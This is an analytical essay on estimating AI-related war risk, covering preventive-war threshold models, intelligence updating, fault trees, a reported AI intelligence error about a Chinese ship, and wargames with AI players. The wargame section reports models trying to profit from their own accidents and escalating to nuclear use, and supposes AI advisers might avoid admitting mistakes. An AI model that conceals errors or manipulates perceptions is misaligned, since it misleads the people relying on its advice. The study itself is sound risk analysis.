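Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruin would be a loss of 100 for a country and an attack has an 80% chance of preventing it. A conventional war would be a loss of 15. Nuclear retaliation would add a loss of 200, and the leader thinks it has a 20% chance of happening. The expected loss from war is 15 + 40 = 55, so an attack is justified only if the leader thinks the chance of ruin without one is above 55/80, or 69%. Without the nuclear risk, this threshold would be 19%. If the leader put the chance of retaliation above 32.5%, the threshold would exceed 100%, and no belief about AI would justify an attack.

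The fear of ruin depends on several separate beliefs, so a leader must be confident in all of them for p to exceed 69%. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to destroy the adversary's sovereignty. If a leader gives these probabilities of 60%, 70% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, p is 21%. A leader who is equally sure of all three would have to be about 88% sure of each to reach the threshold.

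As in the bargaining model, the probability of attack depends on how likely each level of belief is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that p is 10%, a 35% chance that it is 40%, a 10% chance that it is 60%, and a 5% chance that it is 80%. Only 80% exceeds the 69% threshold, so the chance that leaders decide to attack is 5%. If they thought retaliation was slightly less likely (14.5% instead of 20%), the threshold would fall to 55% and the chance of attack would triple to 15%.

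### How intelligence reports change a belief

Leaders revise their beliefs as intelligence reports come in. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a threat is real after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by how likely the report is if the threat is real and divided by how likely it is if the threat isn't. Suppose a leader starts with a 20% probability (p) that the threat is real, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report is equally reliable whether or not the threat is real.

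| Reliability of each report | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After one reassuring report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 14% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 6% |
| 95% | 83% | 99% | 1% |

With a threshold of 69%, a single alarm leads to an attack only if the source is 95% reliable. If the source is 80% reliable, it takes two alarms.

A second alarm should raise p only if it is independent of the first. If two agencies rely on the same informant, their reports count as one, and p should stay at 50%. A leader who didn't know they shared an informant would raise p to 80% and attack. The chance of a needless attack is 3% when the reports are independent, since both sources have to be wrong, but 16% when both reports come from one source and the leader doesn't know it.

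Better intelligence can only add to the risk of attack when leaders are calm, and can only reduce it when they are already alarmed. A leader who sees a 20% chance that a threat is real won't attack without a report, but one report from a 95% reliable source raises the chance of attack from zero to 23%. Real threats account for 19 of those points and false alarms for the other 4. A leader who starts at 80% would attack without any report, and the same source lowers the chance of attack from 100% to 77%.

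Reports about timing may matter more than reports about whether a project exists. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets unclear signals about a rival's weapons programme. The strong state's estimate of when the rival will finish predicts preventive war better than the fact that the rival is arming.

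### Does openness make a technology race safer?

Emery-Xu and his co-authors modeled how information affects a race for a dangerous technology. Each of two states has a research capability and chooses how much to spend on safety, which slows its research. The winner uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states. Because that disaster is an accident with the technology, the model measures how much states neglect safety and can't supply a probability of war.

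They compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both states' capabilities. The results depend on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning.

States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are almost level, in which case both cut safety to get ahead. In most races the first effect is stronger, so openness is safer than secrecy, but in very decisive races openness is more dangerous. For the plotted values, openness becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

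In the extreme case, where even the smallest lead is certain to win, and if both states know the gap between them, the leader's level of safety is the gap divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is the share of the prize that a state loses if its rival wins safely. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a 90% chance of disaster, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.9 gives no chance.

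A race is safest when states don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. That isn't a realistic policy for AI, since companies constantly test their own models. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one. If more computing power predictably produces better AI, openness may make the race worse.

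One of their historical cases is a false fear. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four.

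South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and had built six weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. By contrast, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because it suspected hidden weapons programmes, which turned out not to exist.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, use the Iraq war to illustrate their theory of hidden power shifts. Their model predicts peace if a state's military investments are perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. If the state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival can respond. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

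A small game with invented payoffs illustrates how large the effect could be. One state can secretly try to build a weapon, which lowers its payoff by 20 but adds 100 if it succeeds. An attack by its rival stops the project and lowers the state's payoff by 50, whether or not it was building anything. The rival attacks if it detects the project, and is otherwise willing to attack if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the project exists. In equilibrium, each side randomizes its choice so that the other gains nothing by changing its own.

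| Chance of detecting a project | Chance the state builds | Chance of attack | Share of attacks on a state that was building nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 75% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | – |

If the chance of detection is above about 53%, building is no longer worthwhile, so the state doesn't build and its rival has no reason to attack. Imperfect monitoring can keep the peace here, but raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% still leaves almost an even chance of war.

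Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming. The same happens in this game if the rival loses less by attacking and its threshold for doing so falls from 50% to 25%. With a 20% chance of detection, the state then builds only 29% of the time, but 69% of attacks hit a state that wasn't building.

So openness about AI could make a preventive war less likely and a careless race more likely. An analyst who thinks the United States and China are close in AI should not assume that these effects cancel out, because the first changes the risk of war and the second mainly changes the risk of an accident.

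### Can a leading state reassure its rivals?

Another way to keep a rival below its threshold is to change what it believes about the leading state's intentions. But Patell and Guest find that an aggressive state can make both public promises and costly gestures as easily as a restrained state can.

Suppose a war would do 30 units of harm to the United States, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept up to 30 units of harm from a gesture that prevented an attack. The aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would both avoid the war and go on to dominate. It can therefore copy any gesture the restrained government is willing to make, so the rival can't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces.

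A penalty for breaking a promise does more to make the promise credible than a loss suffered either way. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host would seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But a country with overwhelming power might take them back.

The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. But current training methods don't make AI follow these documents reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret model existed without the rule. Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike might help a little. But one earlier war powers bill covered only combat expected to last more than a week, and a strike with AI weapons could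 be over much sooner.

Reassurance can backfire. Patell and Guest warn that announcing new oversight of AI weapons could suggest that such weapons are coming. For the leader with beliefs of 60%, 70% and 50%, an announcement that lowered the last to 40% but raised the first to 80% would increase p from 21% to 22%, making the leader slightly more afraid.

A promise also has to last as long as the advantage does. If each new American president has a 20% chance of being aggressive, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the next six will be, which is above the 69% threshold. For the next two presidents, the chance is only 36%. Reassurance is therefore much easier if the rival expects to catch up within a decade, and Patell and Guest think adversaries may well see an American advantage as temporary.

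### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

American officials often talk about AI as a race that someone will win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread view among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

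In these statements, officials don't say what they think the winner would gain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Bauschard objects that a lead could be in cyberattack, robotics or factory use, and could disappear with the next model release. Leaders have a much stronger motive for war if they expect AI to decide which country survives than if they expect it to decide who dominates an industry.

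Politicians also have other reasons to talk this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done in Washington.

Bayes' rule shows how little a dramatic speech about AI should change an estimate of what a leader believes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a leader expects AGI to be decisive. If 90% of leaders who believe this would make such a speech, and 60% of other leaders would too, hearing one raises the chance only to 27%. Official use of the word "superintelligence" is now even weaker evidence. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Agencies will use the phrase whatever their leaders believe, so their use of it should leave the estimate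 at 20%.

Budgets are better evidence when the spending makes sense only if the leader holds the belief. An expensive programme to protect nuclear forces from a rival's superintelligence would qualify, but general spending on AI doesn't, because it also serves economic growth. If half of the leaders who hold the belief and a tenth of those who don't would fund such a programme, seeing one would raise the probability that a leader holds the belief from 20% to 56%.

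Military doctrine shows what armed forces are preparing for, but governments revise it slowly and know that rivals will read it. Researchers could survey officials directly for the probabilities in the threshold model, though they would rarely reach the few people who would decide whether to go to war.

The evidence about China is weaker, even though most estimates of preventive war depend on Chinese fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Its leaders may doubt that superintelligence is near, or they may expect to copy whatever the Americans build. This judgment doesn't contradict Delaney's estimate of a 70% chance that China would fear for its power if the United States alone had ASI.

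Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If China's leaders do the same, an American company's announcement could alarm them even if Washington had nothing to do with it. But AlphaGo is about a decade old, and military researchers don't decide whether China goes to war.

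American predictions of how Beijing would react are a poor substitute for evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. The warning is reasonable, but it shows only what Americans expect China to think. Even a leader's own words can mislead. In 2017, President Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", yet Russia still has little hope of competing with the United States or China.

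### Will beliefs simply follow capabilities?

One could object that modelling beliefs is unnecessary because leaders' beliefs will soon match what AI can do. Leaders can try the latest AI, their scientists can test it, and spies can report on the rest. A government will notice if AI is powerful enough to threaten its country, and its fear will fade if it isn't.

The theory of war offers some support for modeling leaders' beliefs. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift and instead assumes that they estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but the standard models predict too many, because a leader who isn't sure that a rival will pull ahead has a reason to wait.

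But the case for a preventive attack depends on what AI will be able to do in a few years, and leaders can't be sure of that from today's models. AI is also much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, and the Air Force badly misjudged even how many missiles there were. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable".

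Delay in correcting a mistake also matters more when AI improves quickly. The Air Force's mistake lasted about three years. If leaders took that long to correct a mistake about AI, they would still have time to respond to a ten-year takeoff, but a one-year takeoff would be over before they corrected it.

The objection's effect on an estimate depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible. In the table of beliefs and reality, halving both kinds of mistake lowers the chance of war only from 3.8% to 3.5%, because leaders would fear fewer false threats but also recognize more real ones. If Fearon is right that there are no real threats of this kind, only the bottom row applies, and the chance of war is 3.0% if a quarter of leaders are wrongly afraid and 1% if none are.

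## How is war by error or escalation through military AI estimated?

AI could lead to a war that nobody chose if a military system makes a mistake and people or other machines act on it. This differs from a war that leaders choose to start because of a false belief about AGI. Two of the six pathways that Burdette and his RAND colleagues examined, unintended military action and bad advice, can lead to war through such mistakes.

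### From an AI error to a war

The usual model follows errors forward from the first mistake to the outbreak of war. It multiplies four numbers:

- N is the yearly number of incidents in which an AI error could lead one great power's forces to act against another's.
- u is the chance that nobody corrects the error before forces act on it.
- f is the chance that they then use force against the other side.
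- w is the chance that the fighting grows into a great-power war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N is 10 a year, u is 10%, f is 20% and w is 1%. Forces then act on one error a year, use force by mistake once in five years, and go to war as a result once in 500 years. That is a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, or a 2.0% chance of war in ten years.

The intermediate results help check the inputs. If American and Chinese forces have never attacked each other because of an AI error, an estimate of one such attack every five years may be too high. The final rate is also nearly as high as Clare's baseline of 0.21% a year for war between the two countries from all causes. Anyone who agrees with 80,000 Hours that most wars did not start by accident would want either lower inputs or a reason to think AI makes accidents much more common.

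One such reason is that armed forces are using more AI every year. If N started at 10 and grew by 30% a year, there would be about 426 incidents over the decade instead of 100, and the ten-year chance of war would be 8.2%.

### Fault trees

This model is a simple fault tree. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study how the launch system for America's Minuteman missiles could fail. The analyst starts with the disaster and works back to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, like the steps in a chained decomposition, while an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities a and b, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is close to a + b when both are small.

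Barrett, Baum and Hostetler applied the method to accidental war between the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). The top event in their tree is a nuclear war that begins when one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. An OR gate joins the American and Russian branches, because either country's mistake is enough to start the war. On each side, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to fail to recognise it at successive levels of review, and leaders have to decide to launch.

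They assumed that false alarms occur at random, at a steady average rate. For the American side, they had published counts of the conferences that warning officers held over possible attacks in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They had no such count for the last step, because no leader has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm. Their 90% range for the yearly chance of war was therefore wide, from roughly 0.02% to 7%, or about 0.2% to 50% over ten years. The range was lower when they assumed that leaders would launch only during a crisis.

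For military AI, the OR gate lets analysts treat different kinds of error separately. The invented numbers below add up to 0.2% a year, the same as in the first example.

| Kind of AI error | Incidents a year | Uncorrected | Force used | Grows into war | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False intelligence report | 8 | 10% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| False warning of a missile attack | 1 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0.04% |
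| Weapon selects the wrong target | 0.2 | 50% | 100% | 1% | 0.10% |

Weapon errors make up about 2% of the incidents here but account for half the risk, because firing a weapon is already a use of force. Counting incidents without recording their type would not show this.

Separating crises from calm periods matters even more, because in a crisis officers have less time to check a report and more reason to believe it, and the other side is more ready to shoot back. Suppose one incident in ten happens during a crisis, and the averages are the same as in the first example.

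| Step | In a crisis | In calm times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrects the error | 28% | 8% | 10% |
| Forces use force | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Fighting grows into war | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| All three | 1.0% | 0.006% | 0.11% |

The true average chance of war per incident is 0.11%, whereas multiplying the three averages gives 0.02%. With ten incidents a year, the chance of war over ten years is 10%, compared with 2% using the lower figure. Crises account for about 95% of the 10%. An estimate of accidental war therefore depends heavily on how often the two countries are in a crisis for other reasons, such as Taiwan.

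### The Chinese ship

The most serious AI error of this kind to become public so far happened in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. CNN revealed it on 18 September. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a report that circulated across the US military wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

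*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. In the model, this error counts as an incident and adds one to N.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other report. People across the military read it without catching the error, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

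A closer look at the underlying intelligence stopped the operation by showing that the chatbot had made a mistake. CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reported that this happened "only just before the planned operation". The incident therefore ended at the model's second step, possibly at the last opportunity to catch the mistake.

One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That is probably too strong, because American forces would still have had to board the ship and China would have had to respond with force. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade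 by mistake, which caused a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. These cases suggest w is low for a single mistake in calm times. However, Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, points out that in 1999 relations were friendlier and China's armed forces were much smaller.

### What one near miss shows about the rate

The ship incident shows that an AI error can get through most of the American military's checks and set forces in motion against China. An analyst who had put the chance of this near zero should raise that estimate. The incident also shows that having people involved at every stage is not enough to prevent such an error. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that it happened under direct human supervision.

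A single case is much weaker evidence of how often near misses happen. Suppose the press heard of exactly one in the past year, and that it hears of every one. The true average could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 a year, at 95% confidence. If the press hears of only one in ten (an invented share), the range is about 0.25 to 56.

Nobody outside the government knows how many AI-assisted reports were correct, either. Without that number, the error rate can't be calculated, and one dangerous error in a hundred reports would be alarming, while one in a million might be better than human analysts manage. The total number of reports is probably large. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that military commands around the world use the AI model Claude, and that the Middle East command uses it to assess intelligence, identify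 targets and simulate battles.

The near miss also doesn't show how likely such errors are to be corrected. If the final check catches 95% of the errors that reach it, there should be one mistaken operation for every 19 near misses. If it catches half, there should be one for every near miss. We could narrow this down if we knew why officials looked again at the intelligence, but the public accounts don't make this clear. A rule requiring them to verify the source before any boarding would suggest a reliable safeguard, while a question from one sceptical officer would suggest luck.

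### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

The last steps of the model are the hardest to observe, so researchers have studied them in games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

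Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

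| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or went on nuclear alert in 95% of games. Some press coverage treated that figure as the rate of nuclear use. But Payne wrote, in a post quoted by Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that battlefield nuclear weapons appeared in "almost all games". This is consistent with the lower percentages in the table, because a game counts toward "almost all" if either side used them.

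After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of games without a deadline. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

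The accidents are the part of the experiment closest to this kind of war. They happened in 86% of games, and they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars by turning a severe action into the maximum one. Gemini's all-out nuclear war was the only one a model chose deliberately. Some models also tried to benefit from their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more willing to take risks. If AI advisers reasoned this way in a real crisis, they might recommend against admitting a mistake, which would raise w.

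It is unclear how much of this aggression comes from the models. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear states. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war. Giving one side extra battlefield nuclear weapons did not change that. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side received instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms.

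They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs that vary the goals and the menu separately. Repeating the same game would not help, because a biased model will show the same bias every time. In their Napoleonic games, for example, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the simulated world.

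### Crisis games with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers connected with the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, tested how people respond to an AI weapon that goes wrong. The researchers put 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan involving a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained.

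The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. Some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced one that wanted to preserve the status quo. China's attitude affected what the teams did next. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on the rules the teams recommended.

If real officials also pay little attention to reliability figures, a less accurate weapon won't lead to stricter checks, so the model's input u could rise with the error rate. The effect of China's attitude supports estimating another input, w, separately for crises and calm periods.

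In a later Hoover game, Keating and other players advised China's president. They were told that an AI system for defending ships had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group chose a setting that required a person to approve each shot, but the system malfunctioned anyway, killing American troops and bringing China and the United States to the brink of war. The players' caution is evidence that people are reluctant to hand over decisions to fire, but the game can't be used to estimate how often AI weapons fail, because the malfunction was scripted.

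The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied what difference it makes if a state doesn't know how much AI its rival uses. In its *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played an invented country defending an ally against a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival had. They fixed the rival's moves in advance and made them more aggressive over three rounds.

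The two groups chose similar overall strategies and saw a similar risk of nuclear war. But in the last round, after widespread conventional attacks, the group that didn't know about the rival's AI hit back significantly harder, while the other group preferred limited strikes. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, and that better information about a rival's AI could reduce escalation.

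With only 29 players, a large effect could go undetected, so the findings of no difference deserve less weight than the one significant result. For example, if half the players in a group of 14 and four-fifths of those in a group of 15 chose an option, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. CSIS calls for more games, with more players from outside the United States.

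### From games to governments

Putting the percentages from these games directly into the model would be a mistake, because a game starts in a crisis that its designers have made dangerous, and players expect to do something about it. If w were 75%, roughly the rate at which Payne's models used battlefield nuclear weapons, the first example would give an 80% chance of war within ten years. League and Dawson note that wargames create a strong bias towards action. Real leaders can wait, consult allies or accept an embarrassing compromise, and they know that they and their families could die if they get it wrong.

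AI models are also unlikely to make nuclear decisions themselves. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would give up the most important decision of their life, and notes that an American law calls for human control over nuclear decisions. China's armed forces don't seem to want to delegate these decisions either. A study of more than 9,000 of their published requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decision-making. The tendencies an AI model shows in a game could still affect a real crisis through the advice it gives, but only if people follow that advice.

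Today's AI players also can't reliably stand in for particular leaders. Lamparth and colleagues found that telling a model its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones would have to pass the same test before anyone used them to predict what a leader such as Xi Jinping would do. Human experts are a better substitute, though most of those in the study had an American perspective, and none had been responsible for a country's survival.

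Comparisons within a game are more useful than its raw results. If players respond more harshly when they don't know how much AI a rival has, with everything else the same, governments may too. An analyst could then set f or w somewhat higher when rivals keep their military AI secret, though the size of the increase would still be a judgement.

### Speed, trust and fewer mistakes

The first example counted only errors that AI causes. But analysts also make errors without AI, as they did in the *Yinhe* case, so to find AI's marginal contribution we have to subtract the human errors that it prevents.

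AI could improve several inputs at once. A system that compares satellite images, radar and intercepts might flag a report that makes no sense. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) accepts that carefully controlled AI could help prevent nuclear conflict. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using AI before a crisis to explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. This use could lower w even if AI did not reduce errors.

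On the other side, the main danger is that people trust machine output too much. They tend to check a computer's work less carefully when it is usually right and looks professional, as the ship report did. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify the blind spots in human judgement and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A system that makes fewer mistakes than people do can therefore still increase the risk of war.

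In the invented example below, people working without AI make 12 dangerous errors a year. With AI, people and machines together make 8. As in the first example, f is 20% and w is 1%.

| | Errors a year | Uncorrected | Chance of war in ten years | AI's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 10% | 2.4% | – |
| With AI, checked as carefully as before | 8 | 10% | 1.6% | −0.8 points |
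| With AI, checked less carefully | 8 | 25% | 3.9% | +1.6 points |
| With AI, hardly checked | 8 | 40% | 6.2% | +3.8 points |

AI removes a third of the errors here, but the benefit disappears once the share of errors that nobody corrects rises from 10% to 15%. It could also disappear if AI makes reports so easy to write that analysts produce many more of them. Halving the error rate per report while tripling the number of reports results in 50% more errors.

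The faster forces act, the less time people have to correct an error. If people notice half of the remaining errors every six hours, 6% are left when forces act after a day, 50% when they act after six hours, and 89% when they act after one hour. The officials who stopped the boarding had time to look again because aircraft and boarding teams take time to get into position. They might not have had that time if AI had also planned the operation and a drone had carried it out.

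Leaders warned of a nuclear attack have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to decide how to respond, according to AI Frontiers, which says that new weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences could cut this to less than ten. Keating describes a scenario from the researcher Stephen Herzog that could cut it to seconds. An American long-range conventional missile fails to launch, and an AI system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice makes military sense, but China would have almost no time to work out whether the attack was nuclear.

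Writers often compare the "flash war" that Brundage describes to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped drive the Dow Jones down nearly 9% within minutes. Prices recovered in less than an hour, partly because exchanges could pause trading and cancel some of the trades. A flash war would have to be stopped earlier, because missile strikes can't be undone.

The CSIS players knew of this danger and tried to slow things down. Some wanted to target the rival's decision systems to give people time to respond, and others used diplomacy to make sure human leaders were talking to each other. An analyst who expects governments to do the same should raise u less than the speed of the technology alone would suggest.

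### The least known input

N is probably the least certain of the four inputs. The one public near miss is compatible with anything from one error every few years to dozens a year, and N also includes errors that someone caught earlier. Plausible values for w may differ by a factor of 50, but history is some guide to w, because nuclear powers have clashed before and usually stopped.

Public databases of AI incidents can't fill the gap, because they rely on press reports and count different things. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) describes companies using AI to track American forces and publicise their movements. This counts as an incident because it harmed security, but the AI seems to have worked as intended. In other cases, it isn't clear whether AI played a role, as in Keating's report of an American targeting mistake in Iran that killed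 at least 175 people at a school.

The best evidence would come from the armed forces' own records. For each AI-assisted report or targeting decision that turned out to be dangerously wrong, the forces could record who caught the error, how far it had got by then, and whether a required check or someone's suspicion revealed it. They would also need to record the total number of AI-assisted reports and the same figures for reports written without AI.

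Even a short log of dangerous errors would help a great deal, because the chance that nobody catches such an error before forces begin to move could currently be almost anything. If the log showed 40 errors in a year, three of which got that far, the estimated chance would be 7.5%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 20%. But according to Schuler's account of the CNN story, American military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the output. The Pentagon itself may therefore not know how many such errors it has had.

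American officials once counted their false missile warnings and published the totals, which Barrett and his colleagues later used for one of the few firm numbers in their fault tree. Officials could publish similar totals for AI errors without revealing how any system works. Those totals would leave out errors by the Chinese military, which could also start a war.

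## How are deliberate and inadvertent war kept apart, then combined in one estimate?

Analysts estimate the risks of deliberate and inadvertent war separately because the two have different causes. An accident can lead to war even if neither side expects the balance of power to change.

The risks also peak at different times. Preventive motives should be strongest in the few years when one state seems about to pull ahead, while AI errors should become more common gradually, as armed forces give AI more work.

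A policy that reduces the risk of one kind of war may increase the risk of the other. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to model accidental war between the United States and Russia, and found that lowering alert levels part of the time could reduce the risk. But they want further analysis of how this would affect intentional war before anyone recommends it. Forces on low alert take longer to launch, which could tempt an enemy to strike first. AI may create similar trade-offs. A system that can retaliate within minutes discourages a planned attack but leaves officers less time to notice a false alarm.

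### A rule for sorting cases

Some wars will look both deliberate and inadvertent, so an analyst needs a rule for counting each war only once. One workable rule is to classify a war by the first large-scale attack by one great power on another. The war is deliberate if the leaders who ordered that attack would still have done so had they known the truth about the incident or threat they were reacting to. Otherwise, including when nobody ordered the attack, the war is inadvertent.

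Under this rule, a war is deliberate even if leaders start it because they overestimate a rival's future strength, such as what its AI will soon be able to do. They have still chosen a preventive war, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. This groups together wars that the same policies could prevent. Openness about AI projects might correct exaggerated fears of a rival's future AI, while a hotline and an extra hour to decide might correct a false alarm.

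Cyber sabotage is hard to classify because it can lead to either kind of war. Say China hacks an American data centre to delay a training run, the United States bombs the base the hackers worked from, and the fighting spreads. If the president knew what the hackers had done and ordered the bombing to punish them, the war is deliberate, even though China never expected one. If the malware accidentally spread to a military network and the president mistook this for the start of a larger attack, the war is inadvertent. A chain that starts with any attack on an AI project includes both wars, so the analyst has to remove the inadvertent one from the chain or leave it out of the accident model to avoid counting it twice.

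Another hard case is a strike ordered because an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles. The president chooses to strike, but would not have done so without the false report, so the war is inadvertent. This fits the definition in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (Barrett 2016), where an inadvertent conflict begins when a country mistakes an event, such as a training exercise or a malfunction, for a sign of a nuclear attack or a provocation. If the AI had instead wrongly reported that a rival was a month away from superintelligence, an attack to stop the project would be preventive.

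AI might also change only the date of a war. For example, China might invade Taiwan in 2029 instead of 2033 because it expects AI-guided drones to make the island much harder to take later. If the United States joined, this would be a deliberate war with a preventive motive. AI would add nothing to the probability in a forecast for 2027 to 2036, because the war would have happened in that period anyway, but it would account for the whole war in a forecast that ends in 2030. If wars over Taiwan had a hazard rate of 0.6% a year (an invented figure) and AI brought each of them forward by two years, a ten-year forecast would include about two extra years of wars, or 1.2 percentage points. The analyst also has to remove from the baseline any war counted as preventive.

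Analysts can divide the possibilities more finely than this. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, use 14 scenarios, which differ in whether a state intends to strike first, whether a conventional war or a crisis comes before the nuclear attack, and whether escalation is intentional. Such narrow categories make the causes clearer but leave less historical evidence for estimating each one. Their list of 60 historical incidents averages only about four per scenario.

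### Adding the hazards

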